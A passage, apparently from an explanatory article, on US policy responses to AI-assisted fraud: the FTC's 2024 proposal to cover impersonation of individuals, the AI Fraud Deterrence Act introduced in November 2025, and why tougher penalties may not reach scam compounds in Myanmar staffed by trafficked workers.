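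Other American measures are only proposals. The Federal Trade Commission proposed in 2024 to extend its rule to the impersonation of individuals, such as a victim's grandson. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, introduced in Congress in November 2025, would increase the penalties for fraud committed with AI. Higher penalties might deter scammers in the United States, but they would probably have little effect on the managers of a compound in Myanmar, and none on trafficked workers who run scams under threat of violence.
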